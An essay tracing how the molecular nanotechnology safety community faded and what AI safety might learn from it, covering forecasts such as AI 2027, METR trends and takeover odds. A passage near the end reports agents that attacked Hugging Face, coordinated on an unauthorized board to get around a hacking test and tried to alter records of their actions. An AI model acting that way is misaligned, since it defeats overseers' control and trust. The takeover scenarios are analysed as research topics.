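Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded CRN in December 2002, shortly after *Prey* appeared. Unlike Foresight, CRN worked only on the consequences of molecular manufacturing, which made it the closest thing the field had to a dedicated safety organization.

CRN's founders thought nobody had studied those consequences properly. In their 2005 interview with Rawstern, they described a list of areas that needed research, a website where researchers could compare results, and student projects that CRN coordinated. Phoenix had published a design for a primitive nanofactory in 2003. In 2005, CRN recruited a task force of outside experts, who wrote essays and later the scenarios that included a stalled nanofactory project.

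Treder and Phoenix were much more confident about molecular manufacturing than most chemists. They thought it followed naturally from existing research and could be achieved by an engineering effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In their view, the main breakthrough needed was "not in science, but in scientists," who had to recognize how powerful the approach was. This belief made the policy work urgent, since products might arrive "too quickly for sensible policymaking." It also meant that CRN's case for existing would weaken each year that no products arrived.

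CRN's influence came mostly from its writing. Its argument that factories could not produce gray goo by accident became the community's standard answer, and Nordmann used its forecasts to illustrate what was wrong with speculative ethics. It had much less effect on governments, none of which carried out the large study it wanted. There is no sign that it ever had a major grant. Only two people ran CRN, so it had few reserves and nobody to take over if they left.

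By 2009 Treder was managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded and that covered many technologies. CRN seems to have stopped producing new work around then, without formally closing. Phoenix remained a source on the technology, and he was one of the five experts Open Philanthropy consulted when it reviewed the subject in 2014. CRN's ideas therefore reached a major funder of AI safety after the center had apparently become inactive.

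### Merkle, Freitas and Peterson

Merkle and Freitas stayed with mechanosynthesis rather than switching to AI safety. They pursued it through the Nanofactory Collaboration and the patents held by CBN Nano Technologies. Merkle left Zyvex in 2003 to teach computing at Georgia Tech, and later worked again through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, as did Freitas.

They also stayed interested in medicine and cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Merkle has been a director of Alcor, a cryonics organization, and in 2022 Alcor published a book by Freitas on how medical nanorobots might revive frozen people. Both men still seem to believe in the technology's promise, but after 2006 neither produced anything on its dangers as prominent as the ecophagy paper or their 2004 book on self-replication.

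Peterson stayed with Foresight longest. She co-founded it, led it for much of its early history, and was still on its payroll in 2018, when she received $48,450. Outside nanotechnology, she is best known for suggesting the term "open source software" in 1998. She later wrote *Gaming the Future*, a book about cooperation and computer security, with Duettmann and Mark Miller, a computer scientist from Foresight's early circle.

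### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Some of the MNT community's most important heirs never held a position in it. In March 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, wrote regularly on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed using technology to extend human life and abilities. He wanted to build a "seed AI," a program that would improve its own code until it was far more intelligent than any person.

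Yudkowsky's main reason for hurrying was fear of nanotechnology. Another subscriber, den Otter, quoted his message at length in a reply. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less," and wrote that without some greater-than-human intelligence very soon, "we're dead meat." His most realistic estimate for the AI was 2020, but he expected "nanowar, before 2015." He thought his own project might succeed by 2006 at best, and that the war might come as early as 2003.

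On the realistic dates, the war would come at least five years before the AI that was supposed to prevent it. Yudkowsky therefore thought humanity would probably not survive, and he was "not being picky" about what kind of superhuman intelligence came first. Some people on the list preferred enhancing human minds to building an artificial one. He answered that enhancement would require nanotechnology far more advanced than one person would need to destroy the world. He expected that more advanced nanotechnology in 2040, or 2025 at the earliest.

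Den Otter thought superhuman intelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology, the reverse of Yudkowsky's view. He wrote that nanotechnology and conventional war were "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people," whereas a superhuman intelligence would be completely unpredictable and would have everyone at its mercy. He wanted to delay it and, if necessary, escape to Mars.

Yudkowsky replied the same day, dismissing the Mars plan and defending the gamble. Given a choice between "ravenous goo" and a superhuman AI, he wrote, he would take his chances "on the benevolence of the Power." He argued that there was a significant chance the AI would be kind, while the goo would certainly eat people. He concluded that people should create a superhuman AI "as fast as possible," almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile.

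Nobody had shown that those were the only two choices. If they were, the reasoning would be sound, because a gamble is better than certain death. Yudkowsky did not derive the 30 percent or the dates from anything in the exchange, and when the war did not come, the reason to accept almost any AI disappeared. His later view was much closer to den Otter's, that superhuman AI is the greater danger.

Fear of nanotechnology also shaped the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky and others created in July 2000 to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, which he worked on in 1999 and 2000, set 2010 as the target for such an AI and said that 2005 would be better. These dates were his guess at the deadline for beating "other, more destructive technologies into play," and he did not claim that they were likely. The institute later turned to making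 such an AI safe, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was among the first organizations devoted to AI safety.

Yudkowsky has since called everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete," so the 1999 messages do not represent his mature views. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to developing superhuman AI. He still expected catastrophe but had reversed his advice about AI.

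### Bostrom's order of arrival

Bostrom (2002) made a more careful version of the same argument in *Existential Risks*. He presented an early draft at a gathering of Foresight's Senior Associates in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he thanked Freitas, Treder and Joy, among others, in the published version. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." That concept became central to the later case for AI safety.

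The paper lists ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first, ahead of nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, after the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. Accidental gray goo is sixth, because careful engineers could prevent it with safeguards similar to those in the Foresight Guidelines. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm finding.

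He thought a destructive replicator would be easier to build than a defense against it, which would leave the world vulnerable for a time. He also thought that banning the technology everywhere would be nearly impossible, but that people might be able to influence which technologies came first, an approach he called differential technological development. He wanted defenses to come before weapons, and superintelligence before nanotechnology.

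Bostrom favored that order because a superintelligence could speed up work on defenses against nanotechnology and so shorten the vulnerable period, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He believed that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what," so facing them first would bring help with nanotechnology.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 20 percent risk if people face it alone but only 5 percent if they have a superintelligence to help. The chance of surviving both is then 76 percent (0.8 × 0.95) if superintelligence comes first and 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) if nanotechnology does.

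The result depends on superintelligence being equally risky whenever it comes. If the extra years let researchers cut its risk from 20 percent to less than 5 percent, it would be safer for nanotechnology to come first. Bostrom allowed for one exception, for a different reason: people might want superintelligence to come from copying human brains into computers, and nanotechnology would make that much easier. He gave more attention to the value of delay in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

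Wanting AI to arrive before nanotechnology is different from wanting it soon. If nanotechnology is decades away, AI can arrive first without anyone hurrying. The stall therefore didn't change the order Bostrom preferred, but it removed much of the reason to rush. Anyone who had supported fast AI development as protection against nanotechnology had reason to reconsider.

Bostrom also wrote in his paper that if a country refused to regulate assemblers, other countries might have to use force, because waiting for a demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end." A similar proposal caused controversy in AI safety in 2023, when Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban on training powerful AI. Both proposals rest on the belief that a single violation anywhere could kill everyone.

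### How nanotechnology slid down the lists

Nanotechnology was still near the top of such lists in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford. It no longer had its own entry by 2020, when the philosopher Toby Ord published risk estimates for the following century in *The Precipice*.

| Source | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Deliberate misuse first, accidents sixth | Fourth |
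| Oxford poll, 2008 (median chance of human extinction by 2100) | Weapons 5 percent, accidents 0.5 percent | 5 percent |
| Ord, 2020 (chance of existential catastrophe in the next century) | No separate estimate | 10 percent |

The poll was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, so the exact percentages mean little. The change in position is more informative. It seems to have happened mainly in the first half of the 2010s, when AI systems began to improve quickly at recognizing images and speech, *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience, and Open Philanthropy concluded that atomically precise manufacturing did not yet pose a significant risk.

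Nobody had proved the old fears wrong. If anyone could build a nanofactory, an arms race in nanofactory weapons would be about as dangerous as Treder and Phoenix had said. But judgments had changed about when a nanofactory might be built and whether funders could safely wait. Open Philanthropy's experts thought they could. That is a good reason to put a danger aside, though advocates of early preparation, who had warned since the 1980s that institutions would not have time to react, would have found it hard to accept.

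Much of the remaining fear of nanotechnology moved into scenarios about AI. Yudkowsky had imagined such a scenario as early as August 1999. Given a worldwide computer network, some self-improving AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory, "a Zyvex lab left hooked up to the Internet," everything would be over before anyone had time to panic. At the time he hoped this would happen. In his later writing, a hostile AI designs molecular machines and uses them to kill everyone at once. One of these scenarios prompted titotal to investigate what had become of diamond mechanosynthesis.

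Nanotechnology therefore offers only weak support for some arguments for AI risk, given the chemistry. A superhuman AI might solve problems that Moriarty's team could not, but it would still need experiments. The broader case for AI risk does not depend on nanotechnology, since an AI with harmful goals could also use engineered diseases, cyberattacks or human accomplices.

### Drexler at Oxford

Drexler came to Oxford in the early 2010s and later joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom had founded there in 2005. His book *Radical Abundance* (2013) argued again for atomically precise manufacturing, this time as a factory technology that could do for physical goods what digital electronics had done for information. It also gave his side of how "nanotechnology" had come to mean something else.

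In a London talk, Drexler (2018) said that for years people could respectably discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that now "it's the other way around." He had discussed AI safety with Minsky in about 1990, and Minsky had told him to write the ideas up. He was only now doing so, after what he called "decades of procrastination."

Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One of those tasks would be developing new services, so AI research could speed up without any machine trying to improve itself. He thought people who worried about AI had pictured it wrongly. Before anyone had powerful AI systems to look at, they imagined a single agent with its own goals, modeled loosely on a person.

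Drexler's clearest example was a translation system with more knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives than any person has. It takes in one string of characters and puts out another. He considered this superintelligent but saw no reason to call it an agent. Another service could predict what people would think of a proposed action, and a planning system could use those predictions to avoid doing things most people would hate. For large decisions, a service would offer options and people would choose.

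This closely resembles his earlier argument about nanotechnology. In 2004 he and Phoenix separated the useful ability to make things with atomic precision from the frightening autonomous replicator, and in 2018 he separated intelligence from the autonomous agent. Both times, he also concluded that the greater worry was how people would use the technology. He told the audience to concentrate more on human decision makers who exploit AI than on AI systems that act on their own.

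A questioner at the talk asked whether agents would win out because systems that combine broad learning with broad ability would be more useful. Drexler replied that many services, including self-driving cars, would be agents, but with bounded tasks. He also admitted that a system set loose on the internet to make as much money as possible could produce "nasty scenarios." The comparison with nanofactories weakens his case. CRN had argued that a manufacturer gains nothing from machines that can roam and feed themselves, but a company may gain a great deal from an AI system that acts for longer without checking with a person. Market pressure is therefore less likely to keep the useful ability separate from the dangerous one in AI.

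FHI published the full version of the argument as *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019. The university closed the institute in April 2024. Drexler has since continued in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. One of his themes there is that AI could make so much wealth possible that rival powers would gain more by cooperating than by fighting over it. In 1986 he had hoped that openly sharing the development of assemblers would have a similar effect.

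## Reputation: what AI safety stands to lose if progress slows

The MNT safety community lost much of its standing over machines nobody could build. AI safety researchers can study the systems they worry about, and as of December 2026 those systems are improving fast, so a slowdown is only a hypothesis. But some of these researchers have attached dates to their warnings, the nearest in 2027, and have reason to consider what happens if the events they warned about don't occur by those dates.

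METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long skilled people need, which METR records for a large set of tasks, mostly in software. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for the best public models.

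Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had found the same pace, up from about threefold a year before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Part of the speed came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could increase their spending on it rapidly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but not once it was a large part. By November 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures.

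The rate of AI progress is better established than the level of ability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

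AI systems have also caused real incidents. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board as they looked for ways around a hacking test. Some models tried to delete or alter records of their actions. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot," according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed the count of attackers.

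Nobody ever built a molecular assembler, so none ever escaped. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, companies would still have agents that can escape, and somebody would still have to contain them.

### Muehlhauser's two stunted fields

The funder Open Philanthropy reviewed atomically precise manufacturing in 2015 and was soon asking what AI safety could learn from nanotechnology's troubles. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) examines how young fields of research and advocacy develop, especially when philanthropists try to help them. Muehlhauser chose cases that had useful histories and resembled AI risk research as of mid-2016, because Open Philanthropy was most likely to apply the lessons to that field. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields more quickly.

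Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics had both grown very slowly, and Muehlhauser thought they had made similar mistakes. Their advocates wrote for a popular audience before they had done much technical work. This irritated scientists in the neighboring fields of chemistry and cryobiology, who saw ideas with little scientific support getting more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by dismissing those sciences, which were the natural place to look for recruits and grants. The scientists responded by keeping the advocates out of their fields.

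Muehlhauser's examples of exclusion come from cryonics. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed a society's bylaws to block them from joining, and threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels. Nothing in the history of nanotechnology is quite like this. Chemists mostly ignored Drexler until 2001, and the request to remove the feasibility study from the 2003 law came from a trade group. Smalley also feared that talk of danger would cost his own field its funding, a motive that Muehlhauser's pattern leaves out.

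The part about popular writing fits better. Drexler published in a scientific journal first, in 1981, but *Engines of Creation* reached the public six years before *Nanosystems* gave specialists something detailed to check.

Muehlhauser repeatedly warned against making too much of the pattern. Doubts about whether the technologies were feasible might explain the slow growth entirely, he wrote, and he was "very uncertain" that the other factors had made much difference. He was right to be cautious. The experiments on diamond failed because nobody could get a clear picture of the surface, and better manners toward chemists would not have changed that. (His account is also a quick one, and it dates the federal nanotechnology program to 2003 instead of 2000.)

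His study of bioethics provides a counterexample. Many early bioethicists were theologians and philosophers, and doctors resented hearing about medical ethics from people without medical training. But heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, had raised questions that the medical profession largely declined to take up. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent required one in medical ethics or bioethics. A new field can succeed despite resentment from an established profession if events keep raising problems that the profession has neglected. AI safety now has such events, which the nanotechnology advocates never had.

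### AI safety and machine learning researchers

AI safety also began with popular writing. Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction brought in many of today's prominent researchers, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from a source fairly close to the field. Until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe," David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. One of Drexler's critics had made a similar comparison, speaking of "nanoreligion."

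The technical work came later. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots helpful. Nanofactory designers never gave chemists a tool that useful. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a training program for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

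AI safety researchers neglect neighboring fields more than they scorn them. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at machine learning conferences, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignore the existing literature and "reinvent" its methods. The main online forum for alignment research lets people join only after they have earned existing members' trust, even if they work in the field professionally.

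Speed is a good reason to work this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the current pace. But many safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area share funders, offices, friends and sometimes homes, so a mistaken idea can spread among them without reaching anyone who has a reason to attack it.

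A group of researchers quoted by Transformer criticized research on "scheming," in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compared it to 1970s research on ape language, in which scientists who hoped that apes could learn to sign read too much into what the animals did. The papers on scheming came mostly from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted stricter methods.

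A slowdown would make this problem more visible. Safety researchers could no longer say that review takes too long, and outsiders would have time to repeat old experiments on models that had stopped changing. If many of the alarming results turned out to be over-interpreted, the field would deservedly lose some of its reputation. The Hugging Face investigation is better supported, because OpenAI accepted its main figure against its own interest.

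There is little sign that AI safety researchers are being excluded. Neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton invited Christiano to give a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Hinton's own message there was as chilling as Christiano's. Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. Drexler never had that kind of support from leading chemists.

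But being close to the companies carries a different risk. Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing," meaning that their leaders warn of catastrophe and then present their own safety work as a reason to let them build the technology first. Drexler's circle had a similar problem because its warning and its sales pitch depended on the same claim. If AI progress slowed, people who had always thought the warnings were advertising would feel vindicated, and they might not distinguish between a company's chief executive and an independent researcher. This seems likely to damage the field's reputation more than hostility from academics would.

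### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known dated forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the small AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and in 2021 had written a forecast of the next five years. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes that forecast as one that later read as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history." The blog's author also worked on AI 2027. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

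AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then develops into superintelligence, all during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. Its authors' estimates were already somewhat later than 2027 when they published it.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress on these measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, developments predicted for the start of 2027, about 21 months after the scenario's publication, would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027. Those predicted for the end of 2027 would take about 51 months instead of 33 and arrive in mid-2029. New data later raised the 65 percent estimate to about 75 percent.

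The group's dates moved later and then earlier again:

| Published | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50 percent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

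The November change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that scores on a set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. The extra speed was 0.9 times the earlier rate, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7, which matches the forecasters' figure of a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. That figure put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given it a chance of less than 4 percent.

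### What would count as a miss

The November forecast will have failed if no company has a superhuman AI researcher when 2028 begins. But the forecast was conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown," and people will disagree about how large a slowdown has to be to count as substantial. The milestone also depends on what a company would rather do, which outsiders can't observe. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Neither outcome alone could show that estimate to be wrong.

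Christiano's 2026 statements cover both capability and catastrophe. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began his Toronto lectures by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at 10 percent within one year and near 50 percent within three if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

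If there is no takeover by November 2027, that will not show Christiano was wrong, since he gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. On his numbers, even three years without a takeover would be about as likely as not. His estimate of capability is easier to test. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without any slowing, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. One year without it would not refute him either. But if the companies continued at full speed until late 2029 and their systems were only slightly better than today's, it would be fair to say he had misjudged the situation.

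Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has made a forecast that doesn't involve a catastrophe. He puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent or higher, meaning roughly an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. Minimal AGI will not have arrived in time if, at the start of 2028, the best systems still can't do some ordinary kind of thinking that most people can. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 65 percent, for example, would score 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't, while someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25 either way. Readers could learn a good deal about Legg's judgment from twenty scored forecasts, but little from one.

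Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative." METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her January forecast, though it came from a different and harder set of tasks. That forecast may have been better than she thought two months after making it.

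### How critics and the press treated the changes

Critics started checking AI 2027 within months, which was possible because it included so many numbers. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader pointed out that GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, whereas one of the scenario's curves reached four hours by the end of 2025. Another noted that the best score on a programming test was 75 percent, when under the scenario it should have been about to reach 85. Both criticisms were fair, and AI 2027's own grading in February found a similar shortfall.

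Newspapers were less precise about AI Futures Project's later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. *The Guardian* ran nearly the same headline. But the update gave no date for the destruction of humanity, as the Irish Examiner article says further down. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters complained of "substantial errors" in the coverage. Drexler had similar trouble in 2004, when reporters treated his retreat from gray goo as a confession.

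In November 2026 the dates moved the other way. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reported in its headline that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his position. Headlines also reported Christiano's numbers, often without the conditions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gave only the probability, while EconoTimes included "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps" in its headline. Wells's subheading said that AI would "probably" kill most of us. But Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano as saying that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That is alarming, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

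Skeptics also had evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on how AI performs in research at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario gave task lengths more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than a test, but one this large is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat test results as a measure of useful work. The gap is weaker evidence that progress is slow, since AI can improve at both tests and real work at the same time.

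If progress slowed, many people would notice at the same time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that many of them first encountered the case for taking AI seriously through METR's graph. A field that relies heavily on one upward trend will find it awkward to explain why its concerns remain valid when that trend slows.

### Crying wolf

One argument, based on Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, is that each alarming date that passes uneventfully will make officials and the public less willing to listen to later warnings, including correct ones. On this view, researchers should keep their most frightening estimates to themselves until the evidence is much stronger.

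Unlike the boy who cried wolf, though, a person who honestly reports a 10 percent risk is not lying. Nine out of ten such warnings should turn out to be followed by no disaster. It can still be right to act on them, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that will probably never burn down.

A listener should still learn something from a quiet period. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the risk of a takeover over three years is 50 percent, as Christiano suggests, or only 2 percent. After three quiet years without any special precautions, she should put the chance that he was right at about 34 percent (0.25 ÷ 0.74), which is a real loss of confidence but far from a refutation. Quiet years can't be explained away indefinitely, though. If the risk were 10 percent every year, the chance of twenty safe years would be about 12 percent, so after twenty such years listeners would be right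 to suspect that a claim of 10 percent was too high.

The crying-wolf argument is stronger when the response is expensive. It costs little to fund more tests of AI models, so a false alarm that leads only to more testing does little damage. Christiano wants the companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately, which would cost them a great deal. If they stopped and no disaster followed, people would disagree about whether the pause had prevented one or none had been coming.

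Staying silent is also risky. Researchers who expect a catastrophe and don't mention it leave politicians to learn about AI from the companies selling it. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier at the company to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. If it later came out that safety researchers had hidden a date they believed in, their reputation would probably suffer more than if they had been wrong.

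Some evidence from other fields suggests that false alarms do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But people there hear tornado warnings often and can see whether a tornado came. Forecasts of superintelligence are rare, and few people remember exactly what anyone predicted.

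The history of nanotechnology gives little support to the argument that failed warnings discredit the people who make them. Nanotechnology's advocates had lost their standing by 2003, before the date of any prominent forecast had passed, because scientists had doubted them from the start. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of a nanotechnology war before 2015 was wrong, and he became far more influential afterward, though few people had heard the forecast.

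The AI 2027 group's reputation has also survived the first public revision of its forecast. In September 2026, eight months after the headlines about the group's later date for the end of humanity, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. This is only one case, and AI had advanced quickly in the meantime. Without that progress, he might not have been invited.

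### Forecasts that can be wrong without disgrace

Forecasters can reduce the damage by putting the condition in the same sentence as the date, as in "Likely in 2027 unless the companies slow down." Reporters are then less likely to leave out the condition. Forecasters should also say in advance how much slowing would count. Otherwise, citing a delay will look like a convenient excuse, particularly from people who are themselves asking for a pause. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five colleagues proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and readers could easily mistake that proposal for a new forecast.

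It also helps forecasters to publish what evidence would change their minds, preferably evidence that would arrive well before the date they predict. For instance, someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could say now how far that date would move if the doubling time of METR's horizon rose from 3.6 months to a year. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) shows how to explain a change of mind after new evidence arrives. Davidson wrote that METR's findings had strongly increased his expectation that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately increased his expectation of a runaway acceleration afterward, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still hold it back. If progress later stalls for that reason, readers can see which part of his view was right.

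The November forecasts relied on METR's assessment more than on any other source, but METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. If the forecasts turn out to be wrong, outsiders will have trouble finding out why, and they may conclude that the secrecy hid a weak case.

Researchers should say so plainly and soon when a claim they made no longer holds. Cotra acknowledged her mistake in the title of her post, and Lifland and colleagues used part of theirs to explain why their model had failed. The nanotechnology advocates, by contrast, took twelve years to publicize their switch from replicators to factories. The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecast dates every quarter, which gives newspapers more changes to report but makes each one less newsworthy.

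A plan for AI safety also has to work if the forecast behind it is wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under half and criticizes plans that assume there is more time. He is equally critical of a plan that needs the decisive events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

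## Funding, institutions and rules: what could outlast a slowdown in AI

If AI progress slows, someone will still have to be paid to work on whatever danger remains. The MNT safety community had few people in paid roles, while AI safety has far more people and money. How much of that would survive depends largely on the cause of the slowdown. AI methods could stop improving, investors could stop funding AI, or companies and governments could deliberately hold it back.

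### Three ways AI could slow down

The closest parallel to nanotechnology would be a technical limit, where bigger models and longer training brought hardly any improvement. Companies would keep selling the models they had, and those models could still misbehave, so people who test agents or secure computers would probably keep their jobs. Researchers who study superintelligence would find their jobs harder to justify. Grants would probably shrink slowly, because funders would need to see little improvement across several measurements to tell a real limit from a few slow months. Politicians would lose interest unless there were more incidents, which today's agents can already cause.

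A fall in investment would be more sudden. Austin Chen, who runs the grantmaking platform Manifund, asked in October how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) includes replies from about five people. One thought the chance was "not that low" and cited a 10 percent estimate from Anthropic's model Claude. These are guesses, but a one in ten chance is high enough to plan for. Companies short of cash would first cut work that brings in no revenue, including much of their research on future systems. Grants would fall too, since many donors own shares in AI companies. One of Chen's commenters had heard from Anthropic employees that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. If they are right, politicians would probably have a recession to worry about.

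A technical limit could easily cause a crash, because investors have paid for progress that would no longer be coming.

A deliberate pause would have the opposite effect on jobs. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

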